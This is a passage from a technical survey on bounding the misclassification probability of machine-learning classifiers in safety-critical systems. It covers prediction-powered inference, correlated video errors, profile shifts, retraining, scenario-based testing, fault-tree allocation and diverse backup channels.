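A second model can also do some of the labelling. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. People label $n$ random inputs, and a machine judge labels those and $N$ more. Let $y$ be 1 if a person finds the classifier's answer wrong, and $f$ be 1 if the judge does. The estimate is

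$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \omega\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\Big)$$

In the original version $\omega$ is 1. The estimate is then the error rate computed from the judge's verdicts on the large set, plus a correction for the judge's bias, measured on the human-labelled set. This correction cancels the bias on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. The intervals are also valid whatever the judge's quality, though a poor judge makes them wide.

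Suppose the judge flags 1,500 of 100,000 inputs as errors. On another 1,000 inputs, people find 10 errors and the judge flags 14 inputs, 8 of which are real errors. The judge overcounts by 4 in 1,000, so the estimate of λ is 0.015 − 0.004 = 0.011. Its standard deviation is 0.0029, compared with 0.0031 using the human labels alone. The judge agreed with people on 99.2% of inputs, but it barely reduces the standard deviation because the 8 disagreements are nearly as many as the 10 errors.

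*PPI++* (2023) therefore tunes $\omega$, moving it towards 0 when the judge is uninformative. In this example the best value is about 0.56, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.0023, the same as human labels on about 1,800 inputs would give. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the tuned form to measure how much human labelling different automatic scores can replace.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the promise that the tuned version always improves on human labels alone holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. Finding $\omega$ uses up some of the information in the labels, and when there are few labels, this loss can outweigh what the judge adds. For normally distributed data, the tuned version improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is about 0.07 with 200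 labels and easy for most judges to exceed.

Confidence intervals are a bigger problem for a reliability claim. If the assessor tunes $\omega$ on the same labels used for the estimate, the usual interval is always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels and a good judge (correlation 0.81), such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend tuning on one half of the labels, estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging.

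Other work combines the two ways of saving labels. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) chooses which inputs people label while keeping the intervals valid, and treats prediction-powered inference as the special case in which the choice is uniform. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds machine predictions to active testing. It also warns that an earlier estimator uses the second model's predictions without correction, so any error in them carries over into the result.

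None of these methods reduces the number of random labels needed to find errors that both the judge and the suspicion score miss. If all the errors are of this kind and occur on one input in 1,000, an assessor still needs at least 2,995 random labels for a 95% chance of finding one. The methods make an estimate more precise when the scores are informative, which is useful for comparing classifiers or tracking a known error rate. For a strict upper bound without assumptions about the scores, the assessor needs at least as many labels as in plain testing.

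### What each approach assumes

| | Random labelled sample | Cell-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs represent operation | Yes | Yes, but they can be unlabelled |
| Labels are correct | For every sampled input | For the existing labelled data |
| One true label throughout each cell | Not needed | Needed |
| Classifier's commonest answer is right in unlabelled cells | Not needed | Needed |
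| Inputs spread evenly within each cell | Not needed | Needed |
| Independence | Between the sampled inputs | Between all the cells' weights and error rates |

Zhao and colleagues describe their model as ordinary accuracy testing with extra test cases around each original one, and consider it more trustworthy for that reason. But the extra cases aren't new evidence about operation. Running the classifier on a thousand noisy copies of each of 300 photographs gives 300,000 runs from only 300 draws from the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that any other reliability model for deep learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions, but random sampling with an exact bound on the same λ does have weaker assumptions.

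Labelled sampling gives better evidence whenever the assessor can label enough inputs, which is often possible for a claim of 0.01 or even 0.001. When the two methods give conflicting results, as they did for the synthetic data, the assessor should rely on the error count unless someone can show that the sample was unrepresentative or the labels were wrong.

The cell-based model is more useful before deployment, when there are recordings but nobody can label them, and for finding which common kinds of input the classifier handles badly. It is most credible with two or three input dimensions, dense data and an independent source of correct labels. It probably doesn't save labels for very strict claims. Supporting a bound of 0.00001 directly takes about 300,000 clean labels, but the model's assumptions would have to hold to within one input in 100,000, and checking that would probably take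 as many.

### Using both

The Bayesian update that Dong and colleagues intend requires the labelled inputs to be a simple random sample, since the binomial likelihood doesn't apply to inputs that someone chose because they looked suspicious.

There are two other ways to combine the cell-based model with labelled inputs, neither of which requires a value for θ. One is to use each cell's estimated error rate as the suspicion score for choosing which inputs to label. If the cell estimates are poor, the result is less precise but still unbiased, provided every input has some chance of being selected.

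The other way is to treat the cell-based model as the machine judge. Let $u(x)$ be the estimated error rate of the cell that contains input $x$. The assessor averages $u$ over the unlabelled recordings and adds the average of $y - u(x)$ over a random labelled sample. The majority vote in empty cells is already a form of machine labelling, but it lacks this correction. If the 1.8% test error in the running example came from 18 errors in 1,000 points, the average of $u$ would be about 0.005 and the correction about 0.013, which would bring the estimate back to around 0.018. Neither Liverpool paper tries this, but it would need only a modest number of labels and would show how far the cell estimates are from the truth.

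## When operation differs from testing

The exact bound for a labelled sample and the conservative Bayesian update both assume a frozen classifier and independent inputs from one fixed profile. These conditions rarely hold. Successive video frames are correlated, developers retrain networks, customers use products in new places, and much testing happens on test tracks or in simulators.

### Ten seconds of video

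The clean-run formula is not valid for consecutive video frames, because the frames are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 299 frames in about ten seconds. If a classifier labels all of them correctly, the formula gives an unjustified upper bound of 0.01 on the pmi at 95% confidence.

The frames trace a path through the input space, and the inputs the classifier gets wrong form regions of it. A path that enters such a region tends to stay there for a while. For example, a pedestrian half hidden by a van remains half hidden for a second or two. Errors therefore come in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them.

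The simplest model of such bursts comes from a 1973 paper by Klotz. It adds one number to the pmi λ, the probability ρ that an error follows an error. The chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is then

$$(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{(1-\rho)\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)^{n-1}$$

If ρ equals λ, an error makes the next one no more likely, and the expression reduces to $(1-\lambda)^n$. If λ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.9, a burst lasts ten frames on average, and the chance of 299 clean frames is 73%, compared with 5% if errors are independent. A clean run must then reach 2,956 frames to be as unlikely as 299 clean independent frames. As a rough correction, the assessor should divide the number of frames by the average burst length.

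An assessor can avoid most of this clustering by counting encounters, or even larger units, instead of frames. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, suggest that a single trip by an autonomous vehicle could be treated as one demand. At half an hour each, 299 failure-free trips take about 150 hours of driving, and they bound the probability of failure per trip, not the pmi. Trips on the same route in the same season can also resemble each other, but independence is much easier to defend for trips than for frames.

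### Doubting independence

An assessor may suspect that errors cluster without knowing ρ. Salako and Zhao (2022) included that suspicion in the prior in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. In their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor has to state only a few beliefs. The assessor gives the usual confidence θ that λ is at most ε, and a probability κ that errors cluster (ρ > λ). Conservative inference then finds the worst joint prior for λ and ρ consistent with these beliefs.

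After a clean run, the worst prior puts θ at λ = ε with independent errors. It puts κ just above the claimed bound $p$ with ρ = 1, which describes a system that either fails on every input or on none. The rest goes just above $p$ with independent errors. If κ is at most 1 − θ, the lowest confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\kappa)(1-p)^n + \kappa(1-p)}$$

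The last term doesn't contain $n$, so testing cannot reduce it. The classifier with ε = 0.001, θ = 0.9 and a claim of 0.01 needed 83 clean inputs for 95% confidence. If κ is 1%, it needs 100 instead. The confidence then peaks at 98.1% after about 440 clean inputs, drops below 95% after about 1,560, and drops below its starting value of 90% after about 2,300. If κ is 5%, the confidence peaks at 92.9% and never reaches 95%.

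The fall makes sense because a classifier with a pmi of 0.001 should have made about two errors in 2,300 inputs. A flawless record fits better with the hypothesis that something is wrong with the testing. Salako and Zhao give two examples, test cases that happen to be easy and a checker that misses failures.

The formula also limits how much doubt an assessor can have. To reach confidence $c$, κ must stay below about $\theta(1-c)/c$. With θ = 0.9, the limit is 4.7% for a claim at 95% confidence and 0.9% for one at 99%. In a published example with 100,000 failure-free executions and ε = 0.00001, the 99% bound is 0.000047 under independence. With κ at only 0.35%, the bound becomes 0.1, about 2,000 times as large.

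This behaviour doesn't depend on the crude prior. In their earlier paper, Salako and Zhao gave the assessor a complete, smooth prior for the failure probability and a 5% probability that errors cluster. Confidence still rose, peaked and fell towards zero for all three priors they tried, although it fell later for assessors who started out more confident. Confidence in a system that may have no faults at all levels off instead of falling, because a perfect system would also run endlessly without failing, but this exception doesn't help with an image classifier.

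Most of the problem comes from assuming ρ = 1, which means that a classifier that has started to fail never recovers. No assessor believes this of an image classifier, so showing that bursts of failures are short may remove the problem. In the formula, the confidence keeps rising if the average burst is shorter than $p/\varepsilon$ inputs, which is ten in the classifier example. Ten frames is a third of a second of video, so an assessor of a camera system would still have to thin out the frames first.

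One isolated error among many correct answers proves that the system neither always fails nor never fails, but it still increases the number of test inputs required. With the lowest possible pmi set at one in a million, a single isolated error raises the requirement from 83 inputs to 992 under independence, and to about 3,350 with κ at 1%. For a fixed number of errors and an ε above zero, confidence cannot grow to certainty as clean results accumulate, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* concludes that it can after a few failures. The chance that a system with λ = ε makes only one error shrinks exponentially with $n$, while for a well-chosen clustered system it shrinks only as $1/n^2$. In the classifier example, the worst-case confidence is about 99% after 6,900 inputs but 60% after 12,000.

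### Tests drawn from a different profile

Independent tests can still follow the wrong profile. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any component fault, applies the clean-run formula to distance. A test without hazardous behaviour must cover a distance of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the acceptable rate of such behaviour, where α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle whose rate is too high. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that testers must also argue, for instance from their choice of routes, that the drives cover the relevant hazardous scenarios.

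Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat the case where the test profile and the operational profile differ. For a clean run, a bound of this type takes only a few steps to derive. Divide the inputs into classes, where class $i$ makes up a share $P_i$ of operation and received $n_i$ clean tests. If its error rate is $q_i$, the chance of a completely clean run is at most $e^{-\sum n_i q_i}$. The sum in the exponent is at least λ times the smallest ratio $n_i/P_i$. A clean run therefore supports, at confidence $c$, the bound

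$$\lambda \le \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)\max_i \frac{P_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose a classifier passes 2,700 daytime tests and 300 night tests without error. If an operator drives at night 10% of the time, the ratio of driving share to number of tests is 1/3,000 for both day and night, and the 95% bound is 0.001. If the operator drives at night 30% of the time, the night ratio is 0.3/300 and the bound rises to 0.003. The total variation distance between the two profiles is 0.2, so the general bound for a wrong profile allows a pmi of up to 0.201. The class-by-class bound is tighter because the 300 error-free night tests limit how bad the classifier can be at night.

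A class with no tests adds its whole share of operation to the bound. If 1% of operation happens in fog and the tests included no fog, the assessor has to add 0.01. The calculation also assumes that the error rate within each class is the same in operation as in testing, so results from well-lit city streets do not apply to night driving on unlit roads.

If nobody knows the operational mix, the assessor can run the same number of tests on each class. With 1,500 failure-free tests by day and 1,500 by night, the bound is 0.002 for any mix. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, found that in some cases there is a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. He rescaled the bound by how often each segment of a program's code runs. That measure would not work for most neural networks, which perform the same arithmetic on every input, so an assessor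 has to define the classes by what the inputs show.

Wiesbrock suggests reweighting the results of existing train-detection tests that do not follow the modelled profile. This corrects the estimated error rate but doesn't bound the true rate, because a test run with no errors gives an estimate of zero under any weights.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that monitors the operational profile and recomputes the risk when the profile changes. A class with $t$ failure-free tests gets an error rate of $1/(t+2)$, and the risk is the sum of these rates weighted by class frequency. In the day and night example, the risk rises from 0.00066 to 0.00125 when night driving goes from 10% to 30%. About 440 more failure-free night tests would bring it back to 0.00066. Developers can add as many tests as they need to keep the risk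 at a fixed level, use a fixed number of tests to lower it as much as possible, or combine the two.

### A new city or a retrained network

Sometimes the change is too large to express as a new mix of old classes. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2020 vehicle study, considered a car that moves to another city and a car that gets a new software version. They use the same theorem for both. The assessor has a belief about the old case, θ confidence that its failure probability is at most ε, and a belief φ that the new case is no worse than the old. The old case then passes $n_A$ clean demands and the new one $n_B$. If $p_l$ is the lowest possible failure probability, the worst-case confidence that the new case meets the bound $p$ is

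$$\frac{m\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{m\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\phi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

where $m = \theta+\phi-1$. The worst prior has three points. With probability $1-\theta$, both cases are just too bad. With probability $1-\phi$, the old case is nearly perfect and the new one is just too bad. With the remaining probability $m$, both are at ε. If φ is at most $1-\theta$, nothing remains for this good outcome, and the confidence is zero whatever the tests show.

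In the driving example with θ = 0.9, the first city needed 69 million fatality-free miles to support the human fatality rate at 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse (φ = 1), the miles from both cities count together and the second needs none. The second city needs about 19 million miles if φ is 0.99 and about 170 million if φ is 0.8.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed by a car assessed from scratch with θ = 0.9 because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the assessor has no such belief about the second city. The stated beliefs imply only that the car meets ε there with probability at least 0.7. With that belief and no other evidence, the car would need 194 million miles in the second city. The 69 million miles in the first city therefore save about 20 million, or around a tenth. With φ = 0.99, they save 60 million out of 79 million.

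More clean miles in the first city reduce the miles required in the second only up to a point. With φ = 0.8, the requirement falls to about 161 million miles after 358 million clean miles in the first city, then rises to about 258 million after ten billion. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". A car with a fatality rate of ε would probably have had a death in ten billion miles, so a clean record of that length suggests that the first city is exceptionally easy for the car. This makes it more credible, relative to the other hypotheses, that the old city is easy and the new one is dangerous. With φ = 0.99, the car needs no driving in the second city if it has driven between 93 million and 14 billion clean miles in the first, but beyond that the requirement returns.

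The same formula applies to a retrained classifier. The table shows how many clean inputs the new version needs for a bound of 0.01 at 95% confidence, with ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.9 for the old version and a lowest possible pmi of zero.

| Belief φ that the new version is no worse | Old version passed 83 inputs | Old version passed 1,000 | Old version passed 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
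| 0.99 | 24 | 0 | 162 |
| 0.9 | 145 | 207 | 428 |
| 0.8 | 218 | 298 | 519 |

An assessor who can directly justify θ = 0.9 for the new version needs only 83 inputs, so the old record is worth using only when φ is close to 1 or when there is no separate evidence about the new version. Robustness proofs for the old network aren't evidence about the new one, because retraining changes the weights.

Justifying a φ close to 1 is difficult. Zhao and colleagues warn that not every update is an improvement, even when failures are trending downward, and that the latest update is the one that matters for safety. Retraining can fix some inputs and break others, as when adversarial training nearly doubled the test error of the CIFAR-10 network. If the last 20 updates all lowered the failure rate, then starting from a flat prior, the chance that the next one will too is 21/22, or about 95%. Reaching 99%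 takes 98 improvements in a row, and confirming each one takes a lot of testing. Regression tests and simulation, which Zhao and colleagues mention, may provide better evidence.

Comparing the two versions directly avoids φ. If they give different answers on at most 0.1% of operational inputs, their pmis differ by at most 0.001. Checking this requires recorded inputs but no labels, and 2,995 random inputs without a disagreement would establish it at 95% confidence. The comparison works for small updates, but a full retraining usually changes too many answers for it to be of much use.

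### Failures recorded without their type

Even when the system and the profile stay fixed, the log may omit important information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, published in August 2026 by Kizito Salako and Rabiu Tsoho Muhammad, examines what happens when a log records that a classifier failed but not how.

The classifier in the study is a safety monitor that either lets a car carry out its planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). If it lets the car continue, later recordings show whether that was right. If it brakes, the danger may never develop, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The statistical model assumes that these judgements of the monitor's decisions are correct.

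With $P$ and $Q$ as the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative, the likelihood of $k_1$ false positives and $k_2$ false negatives among $n$ classifications is

$$P^{k_1}\,Q^{k_2}\,(1-P-Q)^{\,n-k_1-k_2}$$

An assessor who knows only the total $k$ has to use $(P+Q)^k(1-P-Q)^{n-k}$ instead. The study combines each version of the likelihood with a 90% belief that $P+Q$ is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and with a lower limit either on the sum or on each probability separately.

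If there are no failures, all four combinations require the same number of clean classifications, but after one failure the requirements differ. An assessor who knows the failure's type, but has only a lower limit on the sum, permanently loses all confidence. Under the worst prior, good monitors never make that type of error, so seeing one rules them all out. If both probabilities must be at least 10⁻¹⁵, confidence can recover, but slowly. After a clean run of about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications, offsetting one failure takes about 10¹³ more. An assessor who ignores the type would require about 10¹⁰, a thousand times fewer.

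The assessor who doesn't know the types used a conservative method and still reached the more optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025) wrote that such conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst case covers only the priors that fit the chosen model. When logs don't record types, a safe rule from the 2026 study is to calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and take the lowest. Two failures require three calculations.

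The gap is much smaller for modest claims. In the running classifier example, one error raises the requirement to 992 inputs if the assessor ignores its type, and to 1,178 if the assessor records the type and sets a lower limit of half a millionth on each of the two probabilities. Classifiers with many labels are harder to assess. Ten labels allow 90 possible confusions, and a lower limit for each would be difficult to justify, so it seems better to group errors by how dangerous they are.

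To test its assumption of independence, the study also used a chain with separate states for the two types of failure. As in the earlier work, over a long clean run, confidence rose and then fell towards zero whenever the assessor had any doubt about independence. The study limits its results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

### Staged scenarios and simulators

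Most vehicle developers stage rare situations on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. This is called scenario-based testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that developers using this method cannot yet tell when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether the method improves safety more than ordinary driving does, or how simulator errors affect the result. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, for a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile.

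Their model of finding and fixing bugs shows that neither approach is always better. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a failure in 0.02% of the scenarios the car meets, and engineers fix the fault as soon as a test reveals it. They can run 1,000 tests, either drawn at random from operation or spread evenly over 100 types of scenario, ten of each. The random tests miss the fault 82% of the time. If the fault occurs only in a type of scenario that makes up 0.1% of driving, and causes a failure in 20% of those cases, the ten tests of that type miss it only 11% of the time. If it occurs only in a type that makes up 20% of driving, and causes a failure in 0.1% of those cases, the ten tests miss it 99% of the time.

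A clean result also supports a weaker claim in the staged campaign than in the random one. A thousand random tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability. With a thousand clean staged tests, ten for each type, the class-by-class bound is 0.06 if one type makes up 20% of driving. That bound holds only if the tests within each type are representative, and developers who search for the hardest version of each scenario deliberately violate this condition.

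For simulators, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if, with a stated confidence, the failure probabilities estimated from simulated and real tests differ by no more than a stated tolerance. In their example, 500 scenarios on real roads produce 17 near misses, a rate of 0.034, and 2,000 simulated scenarios produce 45, a rate of 0.0225. The probability that the underlying rates differ by no more than 0.02 is about 0.83, below the required 0.95. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this probability to 0.91. After engineers improve the simulator, 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses, and the simulator passes. A further 50,000 runs then give an estimated simulated rate between 0.0269 and 0.0298.

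That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. For a claim about the road, an assessor has to add the tolerance of 0.02, which gives an upper limit of about 0.05. The 500 real scenarios alone give an exact 95% bound of about 0.051, so the 50,000 simulated runs barely tighten the bound.

The test also becomes too easy to pass as failures get rarer. If neither the real nor the simulated tests produce a failure, both estimates and both variances are zero, and the simulator passes at any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues note that small real samples will usually contain no failures, so the test may pass a simulator that is inaccurate in the same way as the sample. They want to replace it with a Bayesian version that also uses evidence about the simulator's physical models and how its developers built it. This version would give the probability that the real failure rate is no worse than the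 simulated one, which a conservative assessor could use in the same way as φ.

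## From a classifier's bound to a system safety claim

Evidence from the road, a test track or a simulator supports a bound on a failure probability, but the bound is useful only if it is low enough for the system that uses the classifier. A pmi of 0.01 may be harmless in a robot that sorts parcels and unacceptable in one that works beside a gas pipe. Dong and colleagues describe how to work out the required pmi as part of an assurance case. The case starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Because that claim is vague, they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and they ask for a separate argument that the list is complete and valid. They eventually derive the classifier's required pmi from one of those requirements.

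### How safe is safe enough

Dong and colleagues take the system's safety target from existing regulation. British law expects owners to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost and effort of further reduction are out of proportion to the safety gained. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for new medical devices. Another principle compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the people least likely to die.

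These principles can lead to different decisions. An inspection robot that damages pipelines no more often than human divers do would satisfy the French rule. The British rule would also require its operator to fit a cheap second sensor if that could prevent half of the remaining accidents.

For many systems that use machine learning, Dong and colleagues think the most promising target is average human performance, as in studies that compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Setting this target requires good records of human performance. Suppose divers have damaged an asset 5 times in 50,000 inspections. The best estimate of their accident rate is 1 in 10,000, but the lower 95% confidence bound is about 4 in 100,000. An assessor who wants to be sure that the robot is no worse than the divers should use the lower figure.

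### From hazards to a required pmi

The main case study uses a simulated underwater vehicle, modelled on a small commercial robot, that follows a route past submerged objects and then docks. YOLOv3, a neural network, draws a box around each object it finds in the camera image and labels it. The analysis starts from the mission requirements, which are that the vehicle should recognise every asset it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each asset, and dock safely.

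A team then looks for ways these things could go wrong, using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. For each flow of data between parts of the system, the team considers a fixed list of deviations, such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value". A misclassification can cause a wrong value in the flow from the object detector to the path planner. The vehicle may then steer erratically, come too close to an asset, hit it or fail to inspect it. The team suggests acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is unsure. Such measures can introduce new safety properties, so the team repeats the study to include them.

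One deviation may have several causes and several consequences, so the results are hard to turn into a calculation. Dong and colleagues therefore write out separate chains of events, each leading from a cause to a consequence. Chains that end in the same accident join to form a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the component failures at the bottom. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate requires all of them. In their example, a misclassified asset leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance.

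They don't report probabilities for this tree, but a small invented one shows how the allocation works. Suppose the vehicle comes too close to an asset if the control software fails, or if the classifier mislabels the asset and a sonar check misses the danger. Let $p$ be the pmi, $s$ the chance that the sonar misses the danger after a misclassification, $q$ the chance of a control failure, and $T$ the tolerable chance of the accident, all per inspection. The requirement is

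$$p\,s + q \le T$$

With $T$ = 0.00004 from the divers' record and $q$ = 0.00002, $p$ can be at most 0.001 if the sonar misses one danger in fifty. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free inputs. If the sonar misses one danger in ten, $p$ can be at most 0.0002, which takes about 15,000. Improving the sonar may be cheaper than testing the classifier on five times as many inputs. Because many combinations of component reliabilities meet the same target, Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of what-if calculations before the engineers settle on one.

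The last step is to compare the allocated figure with the assessed pmi. If the classifier falls short, the developers retrain it or change another component, and the calculation starts again.

However, a fault tree uses the expected value of λ, not a confidence bound, as in the earlier nuclear plant calculation. In the example where 83 clean inputs supported a bound of 0.01, the worst-case expected value after those inputs is about 0.0015. Putting 0.01 into the tree would make λ nearly seven times higher than this already conservative estimate.

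### What counts as one input

A pmi allocated per inspection is hard to interpret until someone defines the input. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. With a pmi of 0.0001 per frame, the classifier would make about 11 errors an hour. To make only one error in 10,000 hours, it would need a pmi of about one in a billion.

Dong and colleagues avoid this by counting only the frame in which an object first appears, for example when it first covers more than a set number of pixels. They also count only the errors that affect safety. If the vehicle meets 50 objects an hour, a pmi of 0.0001 per first appearance gives one error in 200 hours. If a tenth of the errors affect safety, that means one safety-related error in 2,000 hours. Like counting encounters, this definition makes the inputs closer to independent.

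The definition also changes the operational profile. Objects that have just come into view are usually small, distant or partly outside the frame, so the test images should be too. Dong and colleagues don't describe selecting images this way for their vehicle studies. A classifier tested on close, centred views could have a much higher pmi on first appearances than in testing.

Counting only first appearances also leaves out later changes to the label. A wrong first label may do no harm if the network corrects it a third of a second later, and a correct one may become wrong as the vehicle approaches. Another part of the safety case has to cover errors that follow a correct first label.

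### Results from two vehicles

The underwater simulation contained a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. Dong and colleagues collected training images in a large simulated pool and tested the vehicle in a model of their laboratory's wave tank. Their second study used a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. They compared normal and adversarial training in both studies. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the detector finds one kind of object in test images without raising false alarms.

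| Vehicle and object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, mean of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground, mean of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Cross sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

The underwater vehicle's estimated pmi still fell, but the ground vehicle lost much more precision, which is why Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training can harm reliability.

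The means don't show the differences between classes that matter in a fault tree. The network's score for cross signs barely changed, while its score for one-way signs fell by almost half. Underwater, the largest loss was on the docking cage, which the vehicle must recognise to dock. A single pmi has the same weakness, so an assessor should separately estimate the errors that lead to each accident.

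Neither study compares a pmi with a requirement. The underwater vehicle has no numerical target because the accident records of divers and remote operators are missing, and Dong and colleagues urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting them. They describe the hazard analysis only for the underwater vehicle. They consider a full argument that the fault tree is adequate to be outside the scope of their work, and they warn that analysts with too little engineering knowledge may carry out any of these steps badly.

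Dong and colleagues' safety argument covers only labelling, one of the detector's four tasks. The detector must also place the box correctly, detect the object soon enough, and track it afterwards. They propose a separate measure for each task, such as the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, but haven't developed the arguments. If the detector is late for 0.5% of objects, misplaces 0.2% and loses track of 0.3%, and these failures happen to different objects, it fails on 1% of objects even if it labels every one correctly. Lowering the pmi could not then support a claim of 0.001 for the detector as a whole.

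### How small a probability can testing support?

Safety targets for whole systems are often far lower than these. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

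They show that failure-free testing alone cannot support the claim. For an observer with no prior belief, a system that has run for some period without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. Claiming a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. The clean-run formula gives similar results for a classifier. The last column of the table assumes 50 new objects an hour, day and night.

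| Required bound | Clean inputs at 95% confidence | Clean inputs at 99% confidence | Time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 60 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 25 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 6,800 years |

A strong prior belief would reduce the testing needed, but someone has to justify it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million-hour median before testing starts. They considered evidence from past products, development methods, formal proofs and redundant designs, and concluded that even combined it was not enough to justify such a belief. Mechanical engineers can make a part stronger than necessary because failure usually comes from too much of some known stress. Software fails on particular combinations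 of inputs, so it often has no equivalent margin.

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't remove the difficulty. It can't support a bound below ε, so a claim of 10⁻⁹ would need prior evidence for an even lower value.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed ceiling of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for which other engineers have cited the 1993 paper, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can gather. By 2011, faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and whatever judged the answers. Similarly, a simulator could generate three billion labelled images to test a classifier, but the result would then depend on the simulator.

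### Backup channels

If a single classifier cannot reach the target, engineers can add a second channel, so that the system fails only when both channels fail at the same time. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 inputs will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why failures usually are not independent, even when separate teams build the channels. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

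Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a channel built in a certain way fails on input $x$. For two channels built separately in that way, the chance that both fail on a random input is

$$E[h(X)^2] = \big(E[h(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(h(X))$$

The first term is the probability that both channels fail if their failures are independent, and the second grows as difficulty varies more between inputs. Suppose 1% of images are foggy, and each channel fails on a random 10% of those and on no others. Each channel then has a failure probability of 0.001, but both fail on one image in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. Two neural networks that share a camera and a training set probably fail together more often than this, because they receive the same foggy image and have the same gaps in their training data.

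Measuring the dependence between the classifier's failures and its backup's takes about as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly. To show at 95% confidence that the backup misses at most 5% of the classifier's errors, an assessor needs to see it catch 59 errors without missing any. With a pmi of 0.001, finding those errors takes about 59,000 labelled inputs. A failure-free run of the pair on almost the same number of inputs would directly support the same bound of 0.00005 on the probability that both fail. Littlewood and Strigini make this point more generally, arguing that estimating dependence from operation leads back to the original problem.

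A simple backup of a different kind is more promising. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that evidence that a program has no faults is useful when one channel is complex and the other simple. Suppose a classifier has a pmi of 0.001, and an assessor is 99% sure that a plain rule, such as stopping when the sonar detects anything within two metres, has no design fault. Both can fail together only if the classifier errs and the rule is faulty. Whether the rule has a fault doesn't depend on which image arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied even though some images are harder to classify than others. The chance of a joint failure from design faults is therefore at most 0.00001. The assessor must still allow for the sonar breaking down and justify the 99%.

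### What standards and guidance say about numbers

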